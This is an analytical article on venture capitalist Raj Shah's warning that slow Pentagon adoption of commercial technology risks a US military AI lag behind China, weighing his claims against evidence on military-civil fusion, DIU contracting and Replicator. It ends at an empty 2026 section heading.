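# Raj Shah on China and the risk of the United States falling behind in military AI

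## Who Raj Shah is and what he argues

Raj M. Shah is an American venture capitalist and former fighter pilot who ran the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office from 2016 to 2018. He argues that the United States could lose its military advantage, above all over China, because the Pentagon is too slow to adopt technology that private companies already sell. He mostly means commercial technology, which firms build first for civilian customers, such as small drones, cloud software, and the large language models behind chatbots. His complaint is much more about adoption (getting existing technology into regular military use) than about invention.

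Shah has made his case to Congress, in interviews and, at greatest length, in *Unit X* (2024). He wrote the book with Christopher Kirchhoff, who had worked on technology strategy at the National Security Council under President Obama. The two often speak together, and Kirchhoff made some of the remarks that sound most like Shah's.

### Career and present roles

After active duty as an Air Force F-16 pilot, Shah co-founded a cybersecurity start-up, Morta Security, and led it until Palo Alto Networks, a larger security company, bought it and hired him as a strategy director. In 2016 Ash Carter, then defence secretary, asked him and Kirchhoff to relaunch the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx, which Carter had set up the year before to bring commercial technology into the armed forces. Carter had already written a paper in 2001 on how much commercial technology would matter in war,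 Shah recalled in *Silicon Valley and the Future of Warfare*, a 2024 Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview with him and Kirchhoff.

DIUx worked from a decommissioned naval air station next to Google's campus. Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, writes in his review of the book, *"Hacking" the Pentagon to Unclog its Technological Arteries*, that DIUx's two leaders reported directly to Carter and could waive procurement rules. DIUx asked military units what they needed, then gave fairly small contracts to companies that could supply it quickly.

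The office's first success began with a visit to Qatar in October 2016. US commanders controlled military flights over 21 countries from an operations centre there. Airmen planned mid-air refuelling by moving magnetic pucks around a whiteboard, and read figures aloud to one another because their computers could not exchange data. Northrop Grumman, one of the primes (the few large contractors that build most US weapons), was eight years into a ten-year overhaul of the system, and was late and over budget. DIUx assembled a team of coders, who delivered a refuelling app in six months.

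Much of the rest of *Unit X* is about resistance in Washington. In one episode, retold in Responsible Statecraft's hostile review, *Big tech isn't gonna solve our problems*, two congressional staffers tried to cut the unit's budget to zero, and one explained that their boss was angry that none of the money was going to Indiana. Shah says he took sixty overnight flights to Washington to deal with such opposition. The Pentagon later dropped "Experimental" from the unit's name, and the office, now DIU, is still operating. In September, Vincent (2026) reported on its latest scheme for start-ups in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*. Shah used to say that if DIUx really succeeded, the Pentagon would have absorbed its methods and could close it, so by that standard its work is unfinished.

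In 2021 Shah co-founded Shield Capital, a venture capital firm that backs young companies selling to both civilian and military customers. He was still its managing partner in September 2026, when he was due to speak at an investors' conference, according to Informa Connect's *Raj Shah*. The Stimson Center's undated profile, *Raj Shah*, lists his other posts. He chairs Resilience, a cybersecurity and insurance company he co-founded, and sits on the boards of several Shield companies and of the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in new technology in Europe. He also advises the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

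Shah also still serves in the military. He flies F-16s part time in the Air National Guard and directs the detachment of reservists at DIU, as his Foreign Policy Research Institute biography notes. The detachment's task is to put those reservists to work for commands in the field, not to award contracts. Still, he holds a uniformed post inside the office he once ran while investing in the kind of company it buys from.

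### The jet without a map

Shah traces his views to his first combat deployment, in 2006. He was circling above ground troops in Iraq at about 500 miles an hour, often close to the Iranian border, and his F-16 had no moving map, the display that shows an aircraft's position on a chart as it flies. Straying over the border could have caused an international incident. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that, in the same year, he could have rented a small Cessna and had a moving map by putting a $100 program on a handheld computer. The handheld was a Compaq iPAQ, which cost $300 according to the review of *Unit X* that the Hudson Institute excerpts. Shah and several others in his squadron loaded the software onto their iPAQs and took them into the cockpit, where it worked.

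Shah infers that the fault lay with the organisation between the inventors and the troops, not with either group. A cheap product existed and pilots wanted it, but the organisation had failed to supply it. Shah likes to quote Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who said that the Pentagon has an innovation *adoption* problem, not an innovation problem. He repeated the story and the quotation in Resilience Media's *From F-16s to Venture Capital* (2024).

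The story is an excellent illustration of slow adoption, though the comparison slightly favors the handheld, because a device that a pilot carries aboard does not have to work with the jet's weapons or withstand jamming. The story proves nothing about China, since it compares the Air Force with the civilian market, in a war where the enemy had no aircraft. Shah needs several more premises to get from this story to the United States falling behind a rival.

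### The argument, step by step

Shah has never set it out quite this formally, but the argument in his testimony, book and interviews comes to this:

1. Private companies now lead in the technologies that matter most for future wars. This is a factual claim. Shah (2020), in *Testimony of Mr. Raj M. Shah*, named artificial intelligence, autonomy and cybersecurity. The usual history behind it, in which federal research money went flat after the Cold War while the consumer market exploded, is Kirchhoff's telling.
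2. China can direct its companies to military ends. This too is a factual claim. Shah calls the policy "civil-military fusion"; the more common English name is military-civil fusion.
3. The Pentagon is slow to adopt what companies make. Again a factual claim, and Shah puts numbers on it: an average purchase takes three to four years, while a start-up must prove its worth to investors every eighteen months or so.
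4. If this goes on, US military superiority may end, and rivals who see a way to win will be harder to deter. This is a forecast, and a conditional one.
5. Washington must therefore adopt commercial technology faster and on a far larger scale. This is a recommendation. In 2020 it included a tenfold rise in spending on the programmes that had worked.

Shah's forecast could be wrong even if all three factual claims are true. He measures the Pentagon's slowness against the needs of a start-up, but the forecast depends on how the Pentagon's speed compares with that of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. A government with the power to command its companies can still get poor or late equipment from them. Shah told Congress that China was "seamlessly integrating" its economic and military might, and his forecast depends heavily on that integration being seamless. In the same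 testimony he acknowledged that the closeness between Chinese start-ups and the PLA was "perhaps compelled", and compulsion may not produce good work.

The joint version of the claim is broader. Commonwealth Club World Affairs' *Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff*, the notice for a talk by the two men, says China has ordered all commercial firms within its borders to open their research and technology to military use. In the 2024 interview, Kirchhoff, not Shah, said that a Chinese founder might suddenly find a PLA officer on the company's board.

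A second problem is that Shah's recommendation may not follow from his forecast. The reviewer in Responsible Statecraft concedes that the technology in US weapons is often far behind what civilians use, and would replace whatever is not up to its task. But the reviewer calls the authors "techno-alarmists" and denies that better technology would restore American dominance, arguing that the United States did badly in Iraq and Afghanistan because of the missions it chose, even though its troops were well armed throughout. This is a fair criticism of a passage in *Unit X* about America's ability to "unquestionably win wars". It is a weaker objection to the narrower worry about China, because equipment would matter far more in a war between two large modern militaries than it does in an occupation. The reviewer is still right that diplomacy also affects whether such a war happens, and Shah's argument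 barely covers it.

Shah's proposals go beyond purchasing. In 2020 he asked Congress to create a special visa for technical experts and to open military bases in San Francisco and Boston so that engineers and soldiers would meet. The book has five pages of proposals that are his alone, including mandatory national service and a better immigration system. Gerstell thought them all good ideas, "but hardly novel", and wanted more on how to reform weapons buying as a whole. Shah has at least been frank about the trade-offs of such reform, telling his 2024 interviewer that everyone favours innovation but the difficulty is deciding how many fewer troops, fighter jets and aircraft carriers to pay for.

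### How worried he is

Shah's argument depends on when and where he is speaking. In February 2020 he told a House task force that, without an organised effort by the Pentagon, the preeminence of US forces would "no longer be undisputed". That is a mild fear, because a lead can be in dispute for decades without anyone losing a war.

Four years later, in *Unit X*, he and Kirchhoff wrote that the United States "might very well suffer an outright defeat" in a conflict with China. Bilal (2025), who quotes the line in a review for a Pakistani security journal, counts 225 mentions of China in the book and finds its case one-sided. Shah and Kirchhoff also wrote that the country "had fallen dangerously behind its rivals" in technology. That September they published a *New York Times* essay with a similar warning in its headline, *The U.S. Military Is Not Ready for the New Era of Warfare* (Shah and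 Kirchhoff, 2024).

Yet Shah told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2024 that he was "still pretty optimistic". He acknowledged that authoritarian governments were on the rise, that there was turmoil at home, and that the United States and its allies were not certain to keep their lead in AI. But he said that capital and talent move freely in democracies and that people there will take risks. He also said that all the top-tier language models were American at the time, even if China or Russia might have more data or money. He was still optimistic that December, when he spoke to Resilience Media.

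Shah's views are mostly consistent. His warnings are about what happens if the Pentagon fails to change, and his optimism is about what it has to work with. Even the 2020 testimony ended with the claim that the country had everything it needed to prevail except the collective will.

Shah's statements are harder to reconcile on two points. The United States cannot have "fallen dangerously behind" in technology and also own all the best language models, unless "technology" means only what the armed forces have in service, and the sentence containing that phrase does not say so. And in 2020 Shah told Congress that America's pull on foreign technical talent had "withered", but in 2024 he gave the free flow of talent as one of his main reasons for confidence and did not tell the interviewer what had changed. The testimony is probably the better guide to his considered view, because he wrote it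 alone and for people who could question him on it, whereas "outright defeat" comes from a co-written book for the general public.

Shah's more recent writing focuses on the threat from Russia. *Investing in UFORCE*, an undated note by Shah and Kaplan that was on Shield Capital's website by June 2026, explains why the firm invested in a maker of autonomous systems for Ukraine's war with Russia. It does not mention China. As in their earlier work, they argue that the prime contractors keep building the systems they have always built, and that governments also need cheap commercial ones. But they now treat the ability to manufacture at scale as half of the problem, whereas the moving-map story was about software that anyone could download.

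None of that means Shah has withdrawn his warning about China or his optimism of 2024. When General CQ Brown, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined Shield's advisory board, Shah praised his commitment to "maintaining the security edge" of the United States and its allies, which implies that they still have one. A compliment in a press release is weak evidence, but it supports the same reading as the interviews.

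### His financial interest

Shah stands to make money if the Pentagon takes his advice. Shield Capital's first fund raised $186 million for start-ups in artificial intelligence, autonomy, cybersecurity and space, according to Defense Daily's *VC Firm Focused on AI, Autonomy, Cyber And Space Launches New Fund*. He urges the government to buy more in nearly the same fields. The firm invests early, with cheques of $2 million to $8 million according to the National Security Innovation Network's *Investor Spotlight* (2023), and such stakes can become much more valuable when a start-up wins a large customer. For example, Shield co-led the first funding round of UFORCE, and Resilience Media reported in November 2026 that the company had raised $700 million at a valuation of $6 billion. Venture capitalists put a record $37.9 billion into defence technology in a single quarter, according to Garfinkle's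 *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter* (2026).

The firm also has ties to the military and to an established contractor. Dan Caine, a retired general, joined Shield as a venture partner and has since become chairman of the Joint Chiefs (Vincent, 2026, *Gen. Caine urges industry to lean more into 'shared risk'*). Shield also has a strategic partnership with L3Harris, a large contractor, so Shah's interests are not simply those of start-ups competing with incumbents. These ties mean that Shah is recommending the growth of a business he is part of, but they are not evidence that any Shield company won a contract it did not deserve.

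Asked whether defence investing was patriotism or commerce, Shah said that "you can do well and do good at the same time". That may be so, but a financial interest gives even an honest person reason to pick the most alarming facts and leave out remedies that would earn investors nothing. Shah may benefit both from alarm about China, which helps sell the Pentagon on new technology, and from confidence in American start-ups, which helps sell investors on the companies that make it.

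But Shah's financial interest doesn't make his claims false. The Qatar whiteboard was obsolete regardless of who profits from replacing it. Carter was making the case for commercial technology in 2001, and Shah made his own to Congress a year before Shield existed, although he was already an investor by then. It is just as possible that he invested because of what he already believed. Even his harshest reviewer grants that the military's technology is often out of date, though a review of *Unit X* is weak independent evidence for what the book describes.

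Shah's financial interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it, especially for the claims that are hardest to check. Outsiders can measure how long a Pentagon purchase takes or count the contracts that Chinese companies sign with the PLA, but they can't verify his forecast of a future defeat, which is what makes his recommendation urgent.

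## China's military-civil fusion and the evidence for Shah's warning

Shah's forecast depends on China's ability to turn civilian technology into military strength. Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of making private firms, universities and civilian research serve the PLA. Specialists who have read the Chinese laws and contract notices take the policy seriously, but they describe a slower and messier process than the seamless integration Shah described in his testimony.

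### How fusion works

The idea behind military-civil fusion predates Xi Jinping. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, mainly to help the economy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the present policy to Hu Jintao, who introduced it in 2007. Under Xi, its main aim has been to bring civilian technology into the armed forces. His government made fusion a national strategy in 2015 and in January 2017 created a central commission to direct it.

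Beijing now seldom uses the term "military-civil fusion". According to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an article about the five-year plan China issued in March 2026, officials dropped the term because it had become an irritant in relations with Washington, but they kept the policy. Fusion is now part of a broader programme called National Strategic Integration, which Cheung (2025) describes in *Back to the Future* as "opaque and still in its infancy".

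The policy works largely through money and licences. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for CNAS, a think tank that Shah advises, counted more than 35 investment funds dedicated to fusion since 2015, with about $68.5 billion in expected funding. It is unclear how much of that money reached useful projects. Some funds appear to have claimed more than they raised, and some may have passed money back to the state arms makers.

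A private firm that wants to sell to the PLA must meet secrecy requirements and, for advanced weapons work, hold a special certificate. Only about 1,000 private firms had one in 2016. Companies with foreign investors, even from Hong Kong, can't normally get the necessary licences, which rules out many of China's best-known technology firms. A qualified firm can bid for the tenders that the PLA has increasingly published online since 2015. The published contracts are often small, but a winner may later receive unpublished ones, and military sales can bring better margins than the crowded civilian market.

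A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded the drone maker Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and two regional governments invested heavily in it. The company later sold the PLA's Rocket Force the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapons system. Tengden is a success for military-civil fusion, but its founder's background and government funding make it an unusual example of a civilian start-up.

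### Can a Chinese company refuse?

Kania and Laskai found no law to support the Commonwealth Club's claim that every commercial firm in China must open its technology to the military. They traced one popular version of the claim, made by the investor Peter Thiel, to an apparent confusion between China's national constitution and the Communist Party's. The party's constitution binds only party members and mentions fusion in a list of strategies. Legislators had a draft law on fusion by 2018, but it made little progress over the next two years.

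Other laws are vague enough to cause concern. The National Security Law of 2015, for instance, requires all companies and citizens to "safeguard national security" but says little about what that involves. Kania and Laskai also concede that the Chinese state doesn't need a law to take a technology it badly wants. They argue that coercion is a poor way to run an industry. The state can seize an invention, but a modern weapon has tens of thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers, and threats won't make all those suppliers inventive or punctual. Companies can also stall. When a regulator demanded user data from Didi, the ride-hailing company, Didi resisted, then handed the data over on paper.

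Kirchhoff's remark about PLA officers on start-up boards is harder to check, because he gave no example. Kania and Laskai describe party committees inside technology companies and directors with political connections. Both give the state influence, but neither is the same as putting an army officer on the board. An officer may well have held such a seat somewhere, but the PLA publishes thousands of tenders, which fits badly with the idea that it normally buys technology this way.

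The low level of participation also shows that, as of 2019, military-civil fusion was not a general order that firms were obeying. Chinese experts estimated that year that 2 percent of the country's private high-tech firms did any defence work, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. The figure is old, and the pressure on companies has probably grown since. Cheung reports that defence-industry leaders now hold seats on the Politburo and run key ministries.

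Shah had reason to know that fusion was unfinished. When he introduced it to Congress in 2020, his footnote cited Kania's article in The Strategy Bridge, *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*. The article said that Americans sometimes discussed fusion as if it were already accomplished, when it was still "more aspirational at present". Yet in his next sentence, Shah claimed that the integration was seamless. Kania still took the policy seriously. *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023) called it a consequential part of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States.

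### What the PLA buys, and from whom

McFaul and colleagues, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were "nontraditional vendors," their term for companies that report no state ownership. Two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010.

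| Supplier | Total value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about a quarter of the money. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector. Many private firms do sell AI to the PLA, but the old state companies still get the big contracts. Shah complains of much the same pattern in the United States.

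The figures have serious limits. They exclude classified contracts, and more than a quarter of the notices give no price. A company that reports no state ownership may still have some. McFaul and colleagues did not classify the 1,222 suppliers that won a single contract. They also say they cannot tell whether fusion policy caused the pattern they found.

Even so, the nontraditional vendors' published contracts come to only about $50 million a year. In 2020 Shah told Congress that the Pentagon was spending less than $500 million a year with venture-backed start-ups, and called its spending on start-ups and AI research "literally a rounding error". The two figures aren't directly comparable, because his covers every kind of start-up, the Chinese one covers only AI contracts in public notices, and engineers cost less in China. But nothing in the public record suggests that the PLA had found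 a way to spend heavily on private technology firms while the Pentagon had not.

The case for worry rests more on the PLA's pace. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of a fifth. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article from the same Georgetown centre, draws on thousands of the PLA's requests to suppliers over three years. The requests included drone swarms, software to help commanders make decisions, tools for tracking ships and satellites, and systems for making deepfakes. Many set short deadlines, so the PLA can try many things cheaply and drop the failures. Beijing also offers subsidies and tax breaks to civilian companies that adapt their products for military use. This approach is close to what Shah wanted DIUx to do, and it is the best evidence for his warning.

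But a request shows only what an army wants, and the same article lists several reasons the PLA may struggle to use what it gets. The PLA has little combat experience, and China's leaders do not trust its chain of command. They hope AI can make up for weak officers, which could lead those officers to rely on computer analysis they are not equipped to question. The article concludes that the United States still leads in computing power, technical talent and operational experience, and that China's experiments will keep the gap narrow.

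Corruption is a further obstacle. An analysis in War on the Rocks describes recent Chinese plans for military reform that call for tighter budgets and stricter supervision of purchasing, after high-profile purges. These plans suggest that procurement does not work smoothly. But the purges have not stopped the build-up. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) summarises the Pentagon's December 2025 assessment, which found that China was still advancing towards its 2027 goals, including capabilities for a war over Taiwan. RAND (2026) describes the longer aim as matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century, which suggests that China does not think it has already done so.

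### Shah's indicators, six years later

In 2020, Shah gave Congress a few figures to show that China's efforts were "bearing fruit". Most of them measured the size of China's civilian technology sector.

Shah said that China had more supercomputers than the United States, citing testimony that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had given a week earlier. This was true of the TOP500, the standard ranking of the world's fastest machines, which in November 2019 listed 228 in China and 117 in the United States. By 2025 the Chinese total had fallen below 50, partly because Chinese centres had stopped entering their newest machines, so the list is no longer a good guide to who is ahead. It was never a good guide to military strength, because it counts machines regardless of their use. Computing power matters for military AI, but *China's AI Arsenal* lists it among the advantages the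 United States still has.

**Venture capital.** Private investment in Chinese start-ups passed the American total for the first time in 2018, according to the Crunchbase report that Shah cited, but by 2024 American start-ups were again raising far more. In *The Tech Investment Playbook for Victory*, MacCarthy (2024) says that Chinese start-ups raised well over half a trillion dollars between 2018 and 2023, and counts roughly 2,100 government-linked investment funds. MacCarthy runs the venture fund of Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and so has an interest much like Shah's. Neither man says how much of the money went into anything the PLA uses.

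**Government research spending.** Shah claimed that in 2017 the Chinese government spent a larger share of national income on research than the US government did. China's economy was much smaller, so a larger share could still mean less money. His written testimony said only that China was on course to reach parity in absolute terms, but he left that qualification out when he spoke. China has continued to catch up. In 2023, its total public and private research spending was close behind the American total after adjusting for prices, according to OECD figures. Research spending is the most worrying of the broad indicators over the long run, though it covers all research, from crop science to missiles.

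Shah said that the huge amounts of data generated by China's 1.4 billion people had let the country close the gap with American industry. That data may help companies that sell shopping or translation software, but military systems need other kinds, such as classified images of weapons and the electronic signatures of radars. *China's AI Arsenal* reports that the PLA lacks many of these, so China's advantage in civilian data has been of little use to its armed forces.

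At the hearing, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Supercharging the Innovation Base* (2022), Shah also said that the world's most valuable facial-recognition company was Chinese. A company's valuation reflects the earnings investors expect, but the technology also has a military use. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes PLA requests for facial and gait recognition, apparently to help guard military sites. The requests were probably aimed at commercial vendors, which supports Shah's view that the PLA wants what such companies make. They also suggest that the PLA did not yet have all the technology it wanted.

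**Small drones.** Shah told the same hearing that one Chinese company, DJI, had 80 percent of the world market for low-cost drones and "clear ties to the PLA". The market share was a civilian figure, but of all his indicators it comes closest to measuring military strength. Small commercial drones have become weapons in Ukraine with few changes, and a country that can build them by the million has an advantage in a long war. The PLA is now asking for large quantities of small, cheap drones. DJI's ties to the PLA are more disputed. The Pentagon put the company on its list of Chinese military companies in 2022, and in September 2025 a federal judge upheld the listing but rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons. Shah's point about manufacturing would stand even without such ties, because Beijing could use DJI's factories in a war.

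### Language models and distillation

In 2024, Shah told the Council on Foreign Relations that the top language models were all American. This was his most hopeful indicator, and the very best models are still American.

But the American lead has shrunk. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites figures in Stanford's AI Index from Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between competing answers. The gap there between the top American and Chinese models fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. Votes on chatbot answers are a crude measure of military usefulness, and Chinese models may lag further behind on harder work. Still, it would be risky to say today that every top model is American.

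Elbaum blames much of the narrowing on distillation, in which developers send a stronger model a large number of questions and train a weaker model to imitate its answers. They need only ordinary access to the stronger model, so American export controls on advanced chips do little to prevent it. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. The comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the Stanford team started from a Llama model that Meta had already paid to train.

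OpenAI has accused DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, of distilling its models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Distillation is probably only one cause of the narrowing gap, since imitation alone doesn't explain how a company builds and runs a model nearly as good as the original.

Whatever the cause, a narrow gap makes Shah's emphasis on adoption more persuasive. If both armed forces can get models of similar quality, the advantage goes to the one that puts them to good use first. The narrow gap also makes fusion less important, because distillation draws on American products that anyone can pay to use, and DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so the PLA can use them without the company's cooperation.

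The PLA is already paying other companies to build DeepSeek's models into military systems. A private firm called 100 Trust has won some of the largest contracts for this work and holds clearance for classified projects. It has also received a one-year ban from military procurement for submitting falsified bidding documents. The case involves both the kind of private supplier Shah warned about and procurement problems he didn't mention, though one case can't establish how well the PLA uses these models.

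### Does Shah want an American version?

Bilal (2025), in *Book Review*, accuses Shah and Kirchhoff of inconsistency. He writes that *Unit X* presents fusion as part of an authoritarian system while "ironically advocating for the same strategy" in the United States. His underlying worry is reasonable: *Can China's Military Win the Tech War?*, in Foreign Affairs, notes that some Western policymakers have begun to wonder whether the United States needs its own top-down version of fusion.

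Bilal does not mention that China took much of the idea from America. The Kania article that Shah cited describes how Chinese officials studied American defence research and set up a counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In Shenzhen they created a small office for adopting commercial technology quickly, which some Chinese reports called "China's DIUx". Chinese scholars also apply the term military-civil fusion to the American system, and many of them consider it more successful than China's. It would therefore be odd to accuse Shah of copying Beijing because he promoted DIUx, since the Shenzhen office was modelled on it.

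Shah could reply that he wants the Pentagon to offer companies contracts, whereas China can compel them. This is a good reply, but China also relies mostly on contracts and subsidies, so he would have to stop describing it as a country that gets its technology by giving orders. The two systems differ in what a company can do when it doesn't want the work. An American firm can decline publicly and go to court if the government retaliates, while a Chinese firm can stall, as Didi did, but has little protection if the state insists.

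Kania counted the freedom to refuse military work among America's "critical comparative advantages", and warned against browbeating companies for a supposed lack of patriotism. Almost everything Shah proposes is compatible with that freedom. Larger contracts, visas for engineers and bases near technology companies would all make military work more attractive. The exception is mandatory national service, which he supports in the book, and which would compel individuals rather than companies. Bilal's main charge is wrong, because Shah wants the Pentagon to be a better customer, not to have China's power over its suppliers.

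## Buying commercial technology faster

To be a better customer, the Pentagon has to buy fast enough for a young company to survive. In 2020, Shah gave the House Armed Services Committee the example of a 25-person start-up that lives on investors' money and must show progress every 12 to 18 months to raise more. The founders may want to work on national security, but if a military contract can't produce results in that time, they will assign their engineers and sales staff to something else. The company may turn to the Pentagon once it is large and secure, but by then, Shah said, the armed forces will have waited about five years for its technology.

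Standard contracts take too long for start-ups. Kirchhoff told the Council on Foreign Relations that most contracts under the federal procurement rules take 18 to 24 months to award. Shah gives three to four years for an average purchase, perhaps because he is counting something different. A start-up would also need an accounting system that Pentagon auditors could inspect, because the rules suit products such as aircraft carriers, which have very few possible makers and no ordinary market price. The potential reward is also fairly small. Kirchhoff put the Pentagon's weapons spending at $280 billion, compared with $25 trillion for the consumer technology market. Venture firms often told start-ups to avoid government work in their early years, and Shah got the same advice at his first company.

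Chris Brose, an executive at the weapons start-up Anduril who testified beside Shah, said that many firms that did seek government work soon gave up. Of the new companies that sought it between 2001 and 2016, 40 percent were gone after three years and nearly 80 percent after ten. Young firms fail or change direction in every market, so the figures don't show how much of this was the government's fault.

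### Section 815

Pentagon offices could already pay for prototypes through other transaction agreements, which are contracts outside the standard procurement rules. But a company with a successful prototype had no real route to a large order, as Kirchhoff explained in ChinaTalk's *The Pentagon's Innovation Insurgents*. Lauren Dailey, who ran contracting at DIUx, found the unit's solution in section 815 of the latest defence authorisation act. A sentence there let an office turn a successful prototype agreement directly into a production contract. Dailey gave Shah and Kirchhoff a 20-page paper about the section in their first week.

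She and Kirchhoff flew to Washington the next week to see the Pentagon's procurement lawyers, and within little more than two weeks they had agreement on a new procedure, the Commercial Solutions Opening. It works like this:

1. DIU publishes a military problem and leaves companies to propose the solution.
2. Companies send short proposals, and the most promising ones pitch to DIU.
3. DIU signs a prototype agreement with the winner, in about 60 days by Shah's account.
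4. If the prototype works, the Pentagon can order it in quantity without holding another competition.

When DIUx asked to waive an internal Pentagon rule, the rule's owner had 14 days to answer, and any refusal went straight to Carter, the defence secretary. Kirchhoff says this waiver power was the unit's most important early tool, so part of DIUx's speed came from Carter's personal backing, and a later office could not count on having the same support.

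Shah gave Congress an example of how early contact with a company could prove useful. The company sold software that predicted breakdowns in oil and energy equipment and had never worked for the Pentagon. DIUx gave it paper maintenance forms from the E-3 Sentry, a radar aircraft, and the company became much better at predicting which parts would fail. By 2020 it had won a long-term contract worth close to $100 million to do similar work for the F-35 and the Navy.

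In 2024 Shah said that the Pentagon had bought about $70 billion of technology through the new approach. He added that many organisations had done the buying. DIU's own prototype agreements came to about $1.7 billion by the end of fiscal 2023. Neither Shah nor Kirchhoff broke the $70 billion down, but it probably covers other transaction agreements across the whole Pentagon. The Pentagon committed more than $16 billion to prototypes under such agreements in fiscal 2024 alone, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Many of those agreements have little to do with start-ups. For example, GAO's review covered 18 weapon systems that had used them. The $70 billion is therefore good evidence that the contracting method spread, but little evidence of how much commercial technology reached the troops.

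### What Shah asked for, and what DIU got

Shah thought faster contracts were not enough because the sums were so small. In 2020 he wanted Congress to make programmes such as DIU and Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, ten times larger. He also wanted the Pentagon to pick two or three promising technologies and bet heavily on them. He said private investors would then put in $5 to $10 for every government dollar.

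Shah thought Congress had already done most of the necessary work on procurement law. He saw incentives as the remaining problem, since no official gets fired for going too slowly or promoted for going faster. His written testimony proposed a special visa that would put experts in fields such as AI and cybersecurity on a fast track to green cards. He noted that foreigners earned more than 45 percent of doctorates in science and engineering. For close allies, he wanted easier export rules, more data sharing and exemptions from the screening of foreign investment.

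The numbers behind the tenfold request are rough. Shah compared the under $500 million a year the Pentagon spent on start-ups, and the under $1 billion it spent on AI research, with its $243 billion budget for procurement and research. Start-ups got about 0.2 percent of that budget and AI 0.4 percent, or at most 0.6 percent together, close to the half a percent he told Congress. The share would be small even in a well-run department, because much of the $243 billion buys ships, jets and missiles that start-ups don't make. But his request was also modest, since multiplying all start-up spending by ten would have raised it to only about 2 percent of that budget.

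Shah asked for a tenfold increase in DIU's budget, which would have raised it from $41 million at the time of the hearing to $410 million. Congress gave DIU $983 million for fiscal 2024, 24 times the earlier sum, according to *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026). Kathleen Hicks was deputy defence secretary until January 2025, and Aaron Sherman was her speechwriter. In 2025, a spending law doubled DIU's flexible funding from $1 billion to $2 billion.

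The benefit of this spending to the armed forces is harder to judge. DIU made 450 prototype awards between fiscal 2016 and 2023, and it told GAO that 51 percent of completed prototypes had gone into production. That rate is high for experimental work, but it excludes unfinished projects, and only 62 prototypes had reached production. GAO also found that DIU lacked the performance goals and measures to tell whether it was meeting the military's most important needs.

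In fiscal 2023 DIU's spending on commercial companies rose by 145 percent, to $502.5 million, but the number of products that moved on to military users fell from 17 to 10, Defense Daily reported. One year is weak evidence, because a prototype paid for in 2023 might not be ready until 2025. The Pentagon's records are too poor to show whether more spending produces more finished products over a longer period. It counted $2 billion of production under other transaction agreements in fiscal 2024, but it doesn't track how many prototypes led to production under standard contracts. Ten of the 18 weapon systems GAO reviewed were expected to switch to standard contracts, so the $2 billion probably understates how much production the agreements led to.

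### Replicator

In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, mostly drones, within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon calls these systems "attritable", meaning commanders can accept losing them. Hicks wanted them to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. DIU ran the programme, which makes it the best public test of whether the office could take commercial technology beyond the prototype.

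Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years. Kirchhoff put it at roughly 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's weapons buying, and Shah wondered whether 1 or 5 percent would be better. The real share was smaller, about 0.2 percent, based on $500 million a year and Kirchhoff's own figure of $280 billion for weapons.

By the August 2025 deadline, the programme had apparently delivered hundreds of systems. T.S. Allen, who had directed this part of Replicator at DIU, said that "thousands more" were on contract when he left that summer. The Pentagon declined to give figures, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025). The Pentagon later told The Washington Times (2025) that it had moved the whole portfolio from DIU to a new group under Special Operations Command.

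Hicks and Sherman say that Replicator was on track when they left office and that they don't know whether it met its goal on time. They blame some of its difficulties on Congress, which passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. They have a stake in the programme's reputation, but the budget delays are a matter of record. They report that more than 30 companies won contracts and that three-quarters of these were not traditional defence contractors. On the public evidence, Replicator missed its target by a wide margin, but it brought in the kind of supplier Shah wanted and delivered weapons much sooner than a normal programme would.

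The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) raises doubts about whether Replicator's drones have the range for a war in the Pacific and can cope with the weather there. It adds that members of Congress have struggled to get information about the programme. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* supports Replicator but judges that the fully autonomous weapons envisioned for Taiwan were at least five years away. Cheaper drones that still need some human control are easier to jam, and in Ukraine they had become less effective since the summer of 2024. The study also warns that an arms race in such weapons could favour China, which has more factories and lower costs.

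### Adoption in 2026

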